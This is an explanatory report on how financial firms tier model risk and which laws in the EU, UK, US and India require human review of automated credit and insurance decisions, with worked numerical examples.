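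The other four factors are regulatory reporting, financial crime, data sensitivity and reliance on outside suppliers. The JFSC says that not every factor is relevant to every use, and it gives no rule for a tool whose factors indicate different levels. The email tool would be at the higher level for complexity and near the bottom for almost everything else. The general description of the higher level refers only to what the AI could affect, such as customers, core operations or regulatory reports, so a firm that follows it would give the email tool a low rating, which is sensible.

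The right level for financial crime tools is less clear. A tool that "supports" the detection or monitoring of crime is rated medium, while a tool "used in" fraud detection or transaction monitoring is rated higher. Most tools that flag suspicious payments fit both descriptions. A sensible test is whether anyone would catch what the tool misses. Medium is defensible if investigators also look for suspicious payments by other means. If they see only the payments the tool flags, nobody will catch the others, and the higher level fits better.

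The top of the ladder can leave out some of a firm's most important models. The JFSC excludes established statistical models from its definition of AI where other regimes already cover them, such as the internal models insurers use to calculate their capital and the accounting models banks use to estimate future loan losses. A bank in Jersey could therefore list a "higher impact" chatbot on its AI register but not a loss model that affects far more money. The loss model is still subject to its own rules, but the bank's board would need a common scale to compare the two.

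### Loss to the firm and loss to the customer

In the examples so far, harm has mostly meant money the lender loses, as it does in the Federal Reserve's definition of model risk. By that measure, harm to a customer counts only as much as it eventually costs the lender, for example in fines or compensation.

A bank with 100,000 small-business customers might use a rule that freezes any account with an unusual pattern of payments. In a year, the rule wrongly freezes 20 accounts. Each freeze costs the business about $15,000 in missed wages, late fees and lost orders, and one of the owners, a plumber, goes bankrupt. The total harm is about $300,000, or $3 per customer, while the bank spends only a few thousand dollars on apologies. The rule looks trivial whether it is rated by the bank's own losses or by the average harm per customer.

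Suppose the bank scores the rule 1 for materiality, 2 for complexity and 4 for autonomy. The average is 2.33, and the floor has no effect. If the bank instead bases materiality on the potential loss to a single customer, the materiality score becomes 5, the average rises to 3.67 and the floor raises the result to 4, which moves the rule from near the bottom of the inventory to the top tier. A simple way to account for customer losses is to score the loss to the firm and the loss to the worst-affected customer separately, and use the higher score as the model's materiality.

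Most of the newer methods can account for harm to individuals. The Financial Stability Board includes harm to customers in its definition of risk, and the RBI considers the effect on consumers when assessing materiality. The JFSC tells firms to consider whether an output could lead to a denied service, a closed account or a blocked transaction. None of the three sets a numerical threshold for the severity of harm to one person.

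Under a separate RBI provision, a firm should not use any model that harms consumers. Taken literally, this would rule out every credit model, because even with a good scorecard a lender refuses some people who would have repaid. The provision is more useful as a reminder that no amount of profit makes up for serious harm to a firm's customers.

The strongest practical objection to counting harm to the worst-affected customer is that too many models would end up in the top tier, since almost any credit, fraud or claims model could badly hurt somebody. If half the inventory is in the top tier, the validators and the board's risk committee will have less time for each model and can no longer use the tier to decide where to look first. A firm can limit this by reserving the top customer score for harm that is both severe and hard to reverse. A wrongly repossessed car would qualify, because the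 owner may lose a job before anyone corrects the mistake, but a wrongly declined card payment that the customer can retry in a minute would not.

### Split models and stale ratings

A good scoring method will still give the wrong tier if staff apply it to the wrong unit. Suppose a lender puts any model covering more than $1 billion of loans in its top tier. It then splits a scorecard covering $2.4 billion of loans into four regional versions covering $600 million each, and all four fall below the threshold. If they share the code that calculates income, one mistake in that code still affects the whole $2.4 billion.

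The lender may have had a good reason for the split, such as different job markets in each region. If analysts estimated each region's weights separately, an error in one set need not affect the others, and separate validation makes sense. For anything the versions share, the lender should add up the exposure across them before choosing the tier.

A model can also be split by function. The script that cleans the data, the formula that calculates the score and the rule that applies the cut-off may each look minor alone. Separate inventory entries are still useful because different people maintain the parts, but each part's tier should be at least as high as that of the decision it feeds.

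Model owners have a reason to prefer a lower rating, since a high tier means more tests, more paperwork and a longer wait for approval. Even honest owners can lower a rating by resolving each doubtful score in their own favour. Independent risk staff should therefore confirm the scores, and the RBI would have a board committee review the firm's tiering reports at least once a year.

Ratings also go out of date. The Financial Stability Board observes that firms often try AI in less critical work and move it into critical operations as they grow comfortable with it. A lender might pilot a new scorecard on $40 million of loans in January, give it a low tier, and extend it to $900 million in February. If the lender reviewed ratings only once a year, the low tier could last another eleven months. The Board and the RBI therefore combine regular reviews with reviews triggered by events. The Board's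 examples of such events include a decision to scale up, an incident and a decline in performance. DIGIT's list of the final October practices still includes the principle that firms assess risk before deployment and throughout use.

The RBI warns that a provider's updates can change how a third-party AI model behaves, so an update notice from the provider should also trigger a review, even if the firm's own staff have changed nothing since the last rating. A reassessment can also lower a model's tier, for example when the firm has come to understand a complex model better. Staff will probably report changes more readily if they know this.

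### Several models with one flawed input

A firm can assign every model the right tier and still underestimate its total risk. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model. Aggregate risk comes from models depending on each other and from shared data, assumptions or methods, any of which can make several outputs wrong at once.

Suppose a car lender uses five models, which set loan prices, reserves, maximum loan sizes and dealer credit lines, and estimate the future value of leased cars. Each has a 5% chance of a serious error in a given year, and each error would cost $4 million. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five models have one in the same year is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million.

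Now suppose that all five use the same index of used-car prices, and that the 5% chance of error comes entirely from that index, so the models are either all right or all wrong. The lender now has a one in twenty chance of losing $20 million in one year. Its expected loss is $1 million a year in both cases, so a list of individual scores, or even individual expected losses, would look the same.

The index might not count as a model, in which case nobody may have given it a tier. It should have one, based on the combined exposure of everything that uses it. The RBI wants the inventory to include links between models, which can help staff find such inputs if the lender records shared data there too. Staff can then test the effect by lowering the index by, say, 10%, rerunning all five models and adding up the changes. The same test works for a shared assumption, such as an unemployment forecast.

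Dependence on a shared supplier is harder to test. If the lender's underwriting assistant, complaints chatbot and fraud agent all run on one company's language model, a single update could change all three at once, and the lender may have no older version to compare them with. It can at least keep a fixed set of past cases, run them through each system after every update, and raise the rating of all three if their answers shift together.

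## Laws that require a person to review

A firm chooses its own risk tiers, but putting a model in a low tier doesn't exempt the firm from laws that require human review. Some of these laws apply because of what the firm uses the model for, others because of how a decision affects a person, and the EU's AI Act applies partly because of how the model works. A scorecard can be subject to several of these laws, while a formula that prices $2 billion of company loans may be subject to none.

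### Models that set a bank's capital

The European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013*, governs how much capital banks must have to absorb losses. To calculate this amount, many banks multiply each loan by a percentage that the regulation sets. A bank with its supervisor's permission can use its own estimates of default instead, so a mistake in its model changes how much capital it must have.

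Suppose such a bank has $2 billion of consumer loans and expects to lose 60% of the balance when a borrower defaults. Its model estimates the probability of default at 4%, but the true figure is 8%. Under the regulation's formula for ordinary consumer loans, the bank would hold about $13 million too little capital. It would also underestimate its expected losses by $48 million.

Article 174 applies when a bank uses "statistical models and other mechanical methods" to sort borrowers or loans into grades or pools of similar risk. The duty depends on what the bank uses the model for, so it covers a printed table of points and a neural network alike. The article requires good data and regular validation, and point (e) requires the bank to supplement the model with human judgement and oversight. People must review the grades the model assigns, look for errors caused by its weaknesses, and make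 sure that staff use it appropriately. They must also take account of relevant information that the model does not use, and the bank must document how it combines their judgement with the model's results.

For example, a model might put a building firm in a grade with a 1% probability of default, based on its last three years of accounts. The loan officer knows that the firm's biggest customer went bankrupt last week. The accounts don't show this yet, so the officer has to account for it in the rating.

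Article 174 does not say whether a person must look at every loan, but Article 173 does. For loans to companies, banks and governments, someone who does not directly benefit from the lending must complete or approve each grade, and the bank must review the grades at least once a year. For consumer loans, the bank must check a representative sample from each pool every year, so a person doesn't need to look at every customer's file.

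The duty also applies when banks build models. *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (Better Regulation, 2017) reproduces guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for EU bank supervisors. Under the guidelines, banks should assess whether the chosen risk factors make economic sense, measure how human judgement affects the model's performance, and record the reasons for that judgement and the experts involved.

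Article 174 gives borrowers no rights, because the duty it imposes exists to keep the bank's capital sound. If the officer wrongly downgrades the building firm, the owner can't use the article to demand another review.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

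Article 22 applies to automated decisions regardless of how the system works. A refusal under a rule that rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed 45% of income is as much an automated decision as a refusal by a neural network. The amount of money matters only through its effect on the person. Because the article covers only natural persons, a self-employed builder can use it when a bank automatically refuses them a $5,000 loan, but a company refused a $50 million loan can't.

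Although the article is phrased as a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. The ban does not apply if a fully automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

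A lender in the EU therefore has two ways to comply. It can have an underwriter take part in each decision, so that the decision is not solely automated, or it can automate the decision under one of the exceptions and have a person review it afterwards if the applicant asks. The second is much cheaper. If a lender refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants in a month and 2% of those refused ask for a review, its staff review 60 files instead of 10,000.

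The first way works only if the underwriter's involvement is meaningful. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a decision with only a token human step still falls under Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

Automated approvals also need an exception under Article 22, because a loan agreement has legal effects. But approved borrowers have no reason to appeal, so in practice the article leads to reviews of refusals.

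### When a score is itself a decision

Lenders often buy scores from a credit bureau. In *Case C‑634/21*, the CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 on who makes the decision when a bank refuses a loan because of a bureau's score. The case is usually called the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit bureau involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection authority in Hesse and lost. She then appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

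The Court went through the conditions of Article 22 in order:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's probability of repaying.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically from personal data.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases, so the score affected the person significantly.

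The Court found that all three conditions were met and held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that "plays a determining role in the granting of credit". SCHUFA's scoring was therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applied.

The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score's logic to the applicant. The bank might owe her an explanation but generally couldn't give one, because the bureau had kept its method secret.

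Under the ruling, a score counts as a decision only if the lender draws "strongly" on it, and the CJEU set no percentage for that. Suppose a bank refuses 97% of applicants who have a low bureau score. The score may be deciding the outcome, but underwriters who had never seen it might refuse most of the same people because of their debts. The bank could test this by giving its underwriters old files with only the score changed. If most of the refusals become approvals, the score is decisive. Since the Court relied on a plain finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals, I expect this bank would need strong evidence to argue that the score wasn't decisive.

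It is less clear which exception a bureau can use. A bureau usually has no contract with the applicant, but Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", which might include the bank. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German law on scoring was a valid authorisation, partly because that law regulates how firms use scores, not how bureaus produce them. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges.

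### A wider right for EU consumers

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) has given people in the EU who apply for consumer credit a right to human review where a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Applicants don't have to prove that a machine decided alone, and they have the right even if an underwriter made the final decision using an automated score.

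The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also give her point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about this right. If it rejects her application, it must also tell her, where relevant, that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

Skadden's *EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (2025) describes this as a right to human intervention when the rejection is automated. The directive's wording is broader, so a lender that offered reviews only after fully automated rejections would offer less than the directive requires.

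Unlike a regulation, a directive takes effect through national laws, so a borrower normally relies on the national version. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass theirs. The directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, but it would cover the $15,000 car loan.

### Britain's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

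The main change is that a British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions before it automates an ordinary credit decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a shift from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. A life insurer that sets premiums automatically from medical history would have to check these restrictions closely.

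The new British rules require four safeguards when a firm makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means. The firm must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision more explicitly than the GDPR does, as one where "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. A government minister can make regulations that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

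Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* puts the test in usable terms. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The article is about hiring, but the same legal definition covers lending.

At the car lender, an underwriter would probably pass if she reads the file along with the 4% score and can approve or refuse the loan before the customer hears anything. An underwriter who receives a list of yesterday's refusals would not, since those decisions have already taken effect, but she could still provide the human intervention that a refused customer later asks for. An underwriter who has full authority and plenty of time but has agreed with the score 5,000 times in a row is harder to judge, because the scores may all have been right or she may have stopped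 reading the files.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* predicted that the final version would appear later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice. Until the final version is published, the statute is the safer guide.

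### The AI Act's duties for lenders and insurers

The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement applies only if the tool is an AI system under the definition discussed earlier and its use is on the Act's high-risk list. In finance, the list covers two uses: evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

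The list omits large areas of finance, including car and home insurance and lending to companies. Under the Act's recitals, systems used to calculate capital requirements should not count as high-risk either, so a model can be subject to Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation without being high-risk under the AI Act. If a bank uses one machine-learning scorecard both to approve borrowers and to calculate capital, the approvals bring the scorecard under the AI Act.

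Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and in proportion to the risk, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
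- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. A lender that builds its own scorecard is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

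If a health insurer buys a pricing system, the vendor has to supply a way to see and reverse a premium, and enough information for staff to recognise a strange one. The insurer has to choose someone who understands health pricing, train her, and let her change the premium without asking the sales director first. The review depends on both, because a reviewer with that authority can do little if the screen shows only the final price, and a trainee who isn't allowed to change anything can't use the vendor's controls.

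Neither article requires a person to approve every loan or premium. A lender could let the system decide on its own while a trained employee watches the results, reverses bad decisions and stops the system if necessary. The GDPR and the consumer credit rules, which continue to apply alongside the AI Act, determine whether an applicant can insist that a person look at her case.

#### The date these duties begin

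The duties in Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to credit and insurance until **2 December 2027**. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, was published on 24 July and took effect three days later. It amended Article 113 of the Act so that Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain both articles, apply to the uses on the high-risk list from that date. Many summaries still give the Act's original date of 2 August 2026. Some also give 2 August 2028, which is the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

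The lawmakers' stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In the meantime, firms have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The same regulation softened that duty, so firms no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, and they don't have to guarantee a specific level for any individual.

The Act applies to a private firm's system that was on the market or in use before December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. A lender that launches a boosted-tree scorecard in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting Articles 14 and 26, while a competitor that launches the same scorecard a month later must comply from the first day.

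It is unclear how much a lender can change before it loses this protection. Replacing a regression with boosted trees would surely count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether re-estimating the weights every year on fresh data would. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which depends partly on whether the provider planned for the change in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. An older system never had that assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with. Lenders with an old scorecard will be tempted to leave it unchanged for longer than they should.

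### How the Act fits with banking and insurance law

The EBA has compared the AI Act with existing EU rules for banks and payment firms, concentrating on credit scoring. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* summarises the EBA's letter reporting the results to the European Commission. The EBA found that financial services law already addresses key requirements of the Act, and that the Act's duties to monitor systems, keep logs and report incidents complement rules that banks already follow. On human oversight, the EBA cites Article 174(e) of the Capital Requirements Regulation.

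The overlap is only partial. Accurate grades for calculating a bank's capital don't help an applicant who has a stranger's debts on her record. Many consumer lenders also aren't banks, so they have no capital models and no Article 174 process to build on.

Because the AI Act overlaps with financial services law, it allows a financial institution to meet its duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with that law's governance rules. The Act has no equivalent provision for the duty to assign overseers with competence, training and authority, so even a well-run bank needs to check that it has assigned such people.

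The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance and risk management in August 2025. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and creates no new duties, but explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the Act neither prohibits nor treats as high-risk, such as those used to price car insurance and handle claims. EIOPA expects insurers to scale their controls to each system's risk, and its principles include human oversight, fairness, data governance, record keeping and explainability.

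EIOPA's opinion leaves high-risk systems to the AI Act, whose duties for them have been postponed. For now, EIOPA's detailed opinion on AI oversight covers the pricing of car insurance, but neither the opinion nor Articles 14 and 26 of the Act apply to the pricing of life and health insurance. The GDPR and general insurance law on governance still do. A sensible insurer would follow EIOPA's principles for its life and health models anyway until December 2027.

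### Reasons without review in the United States

Federal credit law in the United States gives a refused applicant a right to reasons, but no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender relied on a scorecard, the reasons must be factors that the scorecard used.

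A lender that refuses credit must give accurate and specific reasons, whatever technique it used to decide. It complies by doing so, even if a machine makes the decision and writes the letter.

Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps when the data are wrong. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can dispute the report's accuracy. If she does, the bureau has to investigate, normally within 30 days. The woman with a stranger's debts on her record can get it corrected, but the lender doesn't have to reopen her application, so she has to apply again and may have bought another car by then.

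Reasons help applicants spot errors. If someone who has never missed a payment gets a letter citing "serious delinquency", she knows at once that something is wrong. Reasons help much less when the data are correct but the scorecard can't take the applicant's circumstances into account. A nurse whose income was low last year because she took parental leave needs somebody with the authority to make an exception.

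Some states go further, though mostly for narrower groups of decisions:

- **California, health insurance.** Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool can't make that decision. This is one of the clearest requirements anywhere for a person to decide each case.
- **California, automated decisions generally.** Under state privacy rules, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including lending, must comply with a new set of duties from 1 January 2027. Consumers can generally opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. But the state's privacy law exempts data that are subject to the federal financial privacy law, which takes much of an ordinary loan application outside these rules.
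- **Colorado.** A 2024 law on high-risk AI gave people an appeal against adverse decisions, including in lending and insurance, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026 and have considered replacing it, so a lender shouldn't treat the 2024 text as the current law.

California's privacy rules also set requirements for human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the British test, although the California rules specify what the reviewer must look at.

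### The duties compared

The table lists the duties that are in force or have a fixed starting date. Colorado is left out because its law is unsettled.

| Duty | Trigger | Reviewer | Moment of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 174(e) | Regulated purpose: a model sorts loans into grades or pools for capital | Bank staff; for loans to companies, banks and governments, someone who doesn't directly benefit from the lending | When the bank assigns grades and in regular reviews; a yearly sample for consumer loans |
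| GDPR, Article 22 | Effect on a person: a significant decision that is solely automated | Someone at the firm who can change the decision | Before the decision, or afterwards on request if an exception applies |
| EU consumer credit directive, Article 18 | Regulated purpose and use of personal data: a consumer credit assessment that involves automated processing | The lender's staff | After the assessment, on request |
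| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Effect on a person: a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Someone at the firm who can change the decision | After the decision, on request |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from 2 December 2027 | Technique and use: an AI system for individuals' creditworthiness, or for life or health insurance risk and pricing | People with competence, training and authority, whom the deployer assigns | While the system is in use; no approval of each case required |
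| US Regulation B | Effect on a person or business: refusal of credit | None; the lender must give reasons | No review; notice generally within 30 days of a completed application |
| California medical necessity law | Regulated purpose: a health insurer denies, delays or modifies care | A licensed physician or competent health professional | Before the decision takes effect |
| California privacy rules, from 1 January 2027 | Technique and effect: technology that replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | A qualified person who can overturn the decision, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | After the decision, on appeal |

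## Choosing the form of oversight and naming the people

Where the law requires a person to review a decision, a firm must provide that review whatever tier it gave the model. In other cases, the firm decides what kind of oversight the model gets and who carries it out. If it doesn't name the people responsible, it may discover after a loss that the validators and the lending managers each thought the other group was watching the scorecard.

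### Matching oversight to the model

The Financial Stability Board would match human oversight to an AI system's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. A risk tier already reflects most of these, so it is a good guide to how much oversight a model needs, but it is much less useful for choosing which kind.

The pricing formula and the filing agent from the earlier examples are both in the top tier. A loan officer who checks every price will see 8.75% on the screen and probably won't notice that it should be 9.75%. An independent check of the margins would catch the mistake, as would a second person who approves each change to them. For the filing agent, a person should approve the individual action, because anyone can see that it is about to delete a customer's repayment records.

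To help choose the form of oversight, a firm can ask whether a competent person could see the model's mistake in a single case, and whether that person could act before the damage is done.

| Model | Is the mistake visible in one case? | Is there time to act? | Sensible oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing formula | Rarely | Yes, before the customer signs | Independent check of the figures; a second person approves changes |
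| Credit scorecard | Sometimes: wrong data, but not a wrong weight | Yes | Review of selected applications; monitoring of defaults |
| Trading algorithm | Rarely | Usually not | Limits on orders, live monitoring and a kill switch |
| Filing agent | Yes | Only if the agent has to wait | Approval before any deletion; no access it doesn't need |
| Marketing email tool | Yes, but little depends on it | Yes | Occasional sample |

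Explainability matters because a reviewer who can't see why a model reached its answer has little basis for disagreeing with it. For AI models that a firm can't fully explain, the RBI's June draft suggests other controls, including limits on use and ways to corroborate an output before anyone relies on it. The car lender could run its old scorecard beside the new machine-learning one and send an underwriter only the applications on which their results differ.

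### Who decides what

The RBI's draft defines a model's owner, developer, validator and approver. A working system also needs someone to review cases, an executive accountable for the whole arrangement, and a board committee, each making a different decision.

| Role | What this person or group decides | At the car lender |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Whether the model still suits its use, and when it needs changing | The head of car lending |
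| Validator | Whether the model is sound and fit for its use | A risk analyst who neither built the scorecard nor uses it |
| Approver | Whether the firm may use the model, and on what conditions | The head of model risk, for lower tiers |
| Case reviewer | Whether the model's answer should stand for this applicant | An underwriter |
| Accountable executive | Whether the people doing this work have enough staff, money and authority | The chief risk officer |
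| Board committee | Whether the firm accepts the risk of its most important models | The board's risk committee |

Suppose the validator finds that the analysts built the scorecard without data from a recession. The validator reports the weakness, and the approver decides whether the lender can accept it. The approver might allow the scorecard for a year, on loans up to $15,000, if the owner adds recession data by June. The RBI calls this an approval with exceptions. It expects the firm to record the reasons and set a deadline for the repair, and it expects the board's risk committee to monitor the model more closely in the meantime.

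The underwriter can refuse a loan that the scorecard approved, but she can't change its weights. If she keeps seeing the same mistake, she needs to know whom to tell, and the scorecard's owner must be required to reply.

The draft allows an "individual or function" to hold each of the four defined roles, so a firm could enter "Credit Analytics" as the owner of a scorecard. This is risky because departments merge and change their names, and everyone in a department can assume that a colleague is dealing with a problem. Recording a person, a deputy and the date they took over is safer.

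Small firms will find it hard to fill all the roles. In a co-operative bank with twelve employees, the same person may build a spreadsheet, own it and use it. That person can't also validate it, because the RBI wants validators to be independent of a model's development, ownership and use. The bank could ask someone from another department or pay an outside specialist, though it would remain responsible for the result.

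An AI system can't hold any of these roles. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance in October dropped the June draft's recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", The Express Tribune reports. The Board instead wants firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Supervisors can't hold an agent responsible, so the manager who gives it permissions should answer for how it uses them.

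### Board approval in India

The RBI's draft is unusually specific about the roles of the board and its risk committee. The board approves the overall framework, the firm's tolerance for model risk and the method for setting tiers. The risk committee reviews the validation report for every model in the high risk tier and approves the model's deployment. This applies whatever the technique, so a high-tier pricing spreadsheet goes to the committee just as a high-tier neural network does. Firms can delegate approval of other models.

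Directors on such a committee usually can't check the mathematics, but they can ask what the firm would lose if the model were wrong, whether the validator had any objections, and how staff would work without it. They can also refuse a model that a powerful business head wants. But they have little time. A committee with half an hour for six models has five minutes for each, so the validator's main objection should be on the first page of the report.

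The committee also oversees the monitoring of AI models, models from outside suppliers and models approved with exceptions, whatever their tier. An unimportant marketing tool bought from a supplier could therefore get more of the directors' attention than a mid-tier formula that the firm built itself.

AI models also get extra controls, in proportion to their possible impact:

- The firm decides how explainable the model must be, with a higher threshold for important decisions or large effects on customers.
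- Staff test the model with abnormal inputs and deliberate attempts to manipulate it, and check for unfair treatment of particular groups of customers.
- If the model updates itself, the firm defines what it may change automatically and monitors it more often.
- Customers who deal with an AI system are told so and can ask to switch to a person.
- People periodically review the model's outputs and decisions for anomalies, and can override, suspend or deactivate it.

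The draft leaves the form of oversight open. It lists human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop as possible arrangements and does not require a person to approve every output.

Committee approval and human oversight of AI both survive in the final December guidance, as EconoTimes reported, but firms should check its exact wording.

### The accountable executive in Britain

British regulators can also act against an individual executive. The Senior Managers regime covers banks, insurers and most other firms that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates, including consumer lenders. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in that manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must first show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

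A faulty model is therefore not enough to make an executive liable. Suppose a British lender's scorecard leads it to treat customers unfairly, in breach of the FCA's rules. An executive would have a good defence if they had paid for proper validation, read the report and acted on its warnings, but not if they had left the validation team half-staffed for two years and ignored its complaints.

The PRA expects a bank within the scope of SS1/23, its statement on model risk, to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing that risk. Business heads keep their own responsibilities. If the head of lending uses the car-loan scorecard on self-employed builders, she is responsible for that use, even though the chief risk officer runs the model risk framework.

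The regime has no separate senior role for AI. The FCA explained in 2024 that each senior manager's responsibilities include the use of AI in their business area. This avoids a gap between responsibility for AI and responsibility for lending, but several managers may still share one system. A bank's underwriting assistant could involve the heads of lending, technology and risk, and their statements of responsibilities should specify which of them can order it to be stopped.

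Executives have wanted to know how much checking is enough. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including a clearer explanation of who should be accountable for harm caused by AI. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA replied to the committee's report in April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and AI testing programmes. The examples help, but what counts as reasonable still depends on the manager's role and what she knew at the time.

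Parts of the regime are changing, so a firm should check the current rules on approvals and paperwork before it assigns a role. In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed to simplify the regime, partly by reducing the number of roles that need a regulator's approval in advance, while keeping the principle of individual accountability.

### How many reviewers a firm needs

Suppose the car lender receives 2,000 applications a day and an underwriter needs 12 minutes to review one properly. Reviewing all of them would take 400 hours. If each underwriter reviews files for seven hours a day, the lender would need about 57 full-time underwriters, or about 71 if holidays, illness and training take up a fifth of their time. If the lender refers only 8% of applications to a person, the 160 files would take 32 hours, or about five underwriters.

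The smaller team's five underwriters have 35 hours between them, only three more than they need. On a busy day with 3,000 applications, 8% is 240 files, and the team can spend less than nine minutes on each. If two of the five are ill that day, the time falls to about five minutes, less than half of what they need, even though nobody has decided to weaken the review.

The lender should decide beforehand what to do when the review queue gets too long. It could let the files wait or borrow trained staff from another team. Letting the model's answer stand would be a poor choice, since the lender picked these applications for review because it had doubts about them.

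### Which cases to refer

The lender could choose 8% simply because it has five underwriters. A better method is to compare what a review is likely to save with what it costs. Reviewing an approval pays when:

p × L × c > k + f × m

Here p is the chance that the model is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the chance that the reviewer corrects the mistake. On the other side, k is the cost of the review, f is the chance that the reviewer reverses a good decision, and m is the profit margin the lender then loses.

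A default isn't necessarily a model error, since the lender expects some borrowers to default. In this example, an error is an approval that leads to a loss and that the lender would have refused if it had known the facts, such as that the applicant had invented her job.

The table compares the $15,000 car loan with a $375 loan for a set of tyres. The assumptions for both are a 4% chance of error, a 50% chance of correction, a review cost of $15 and a 2% chance of a false reversal. In both cases the lender would lose 60% of the balance.

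| | Car loan | Tyre loan |
|---|---|---|
| Amount at stake | $9,000 | $225 |
| Profit margin | $600 | $15 |
| Expected saving from review | $180.00 | $4.50 |
| Cost of review | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Expected cost of false reversals | $12.00 | $0.30 |
| Net result | **gain of $153.00** | **loss of $10.80** |

With these assumptions, review breaks even at about $800 at stake, or a loan of roughly $1,340.

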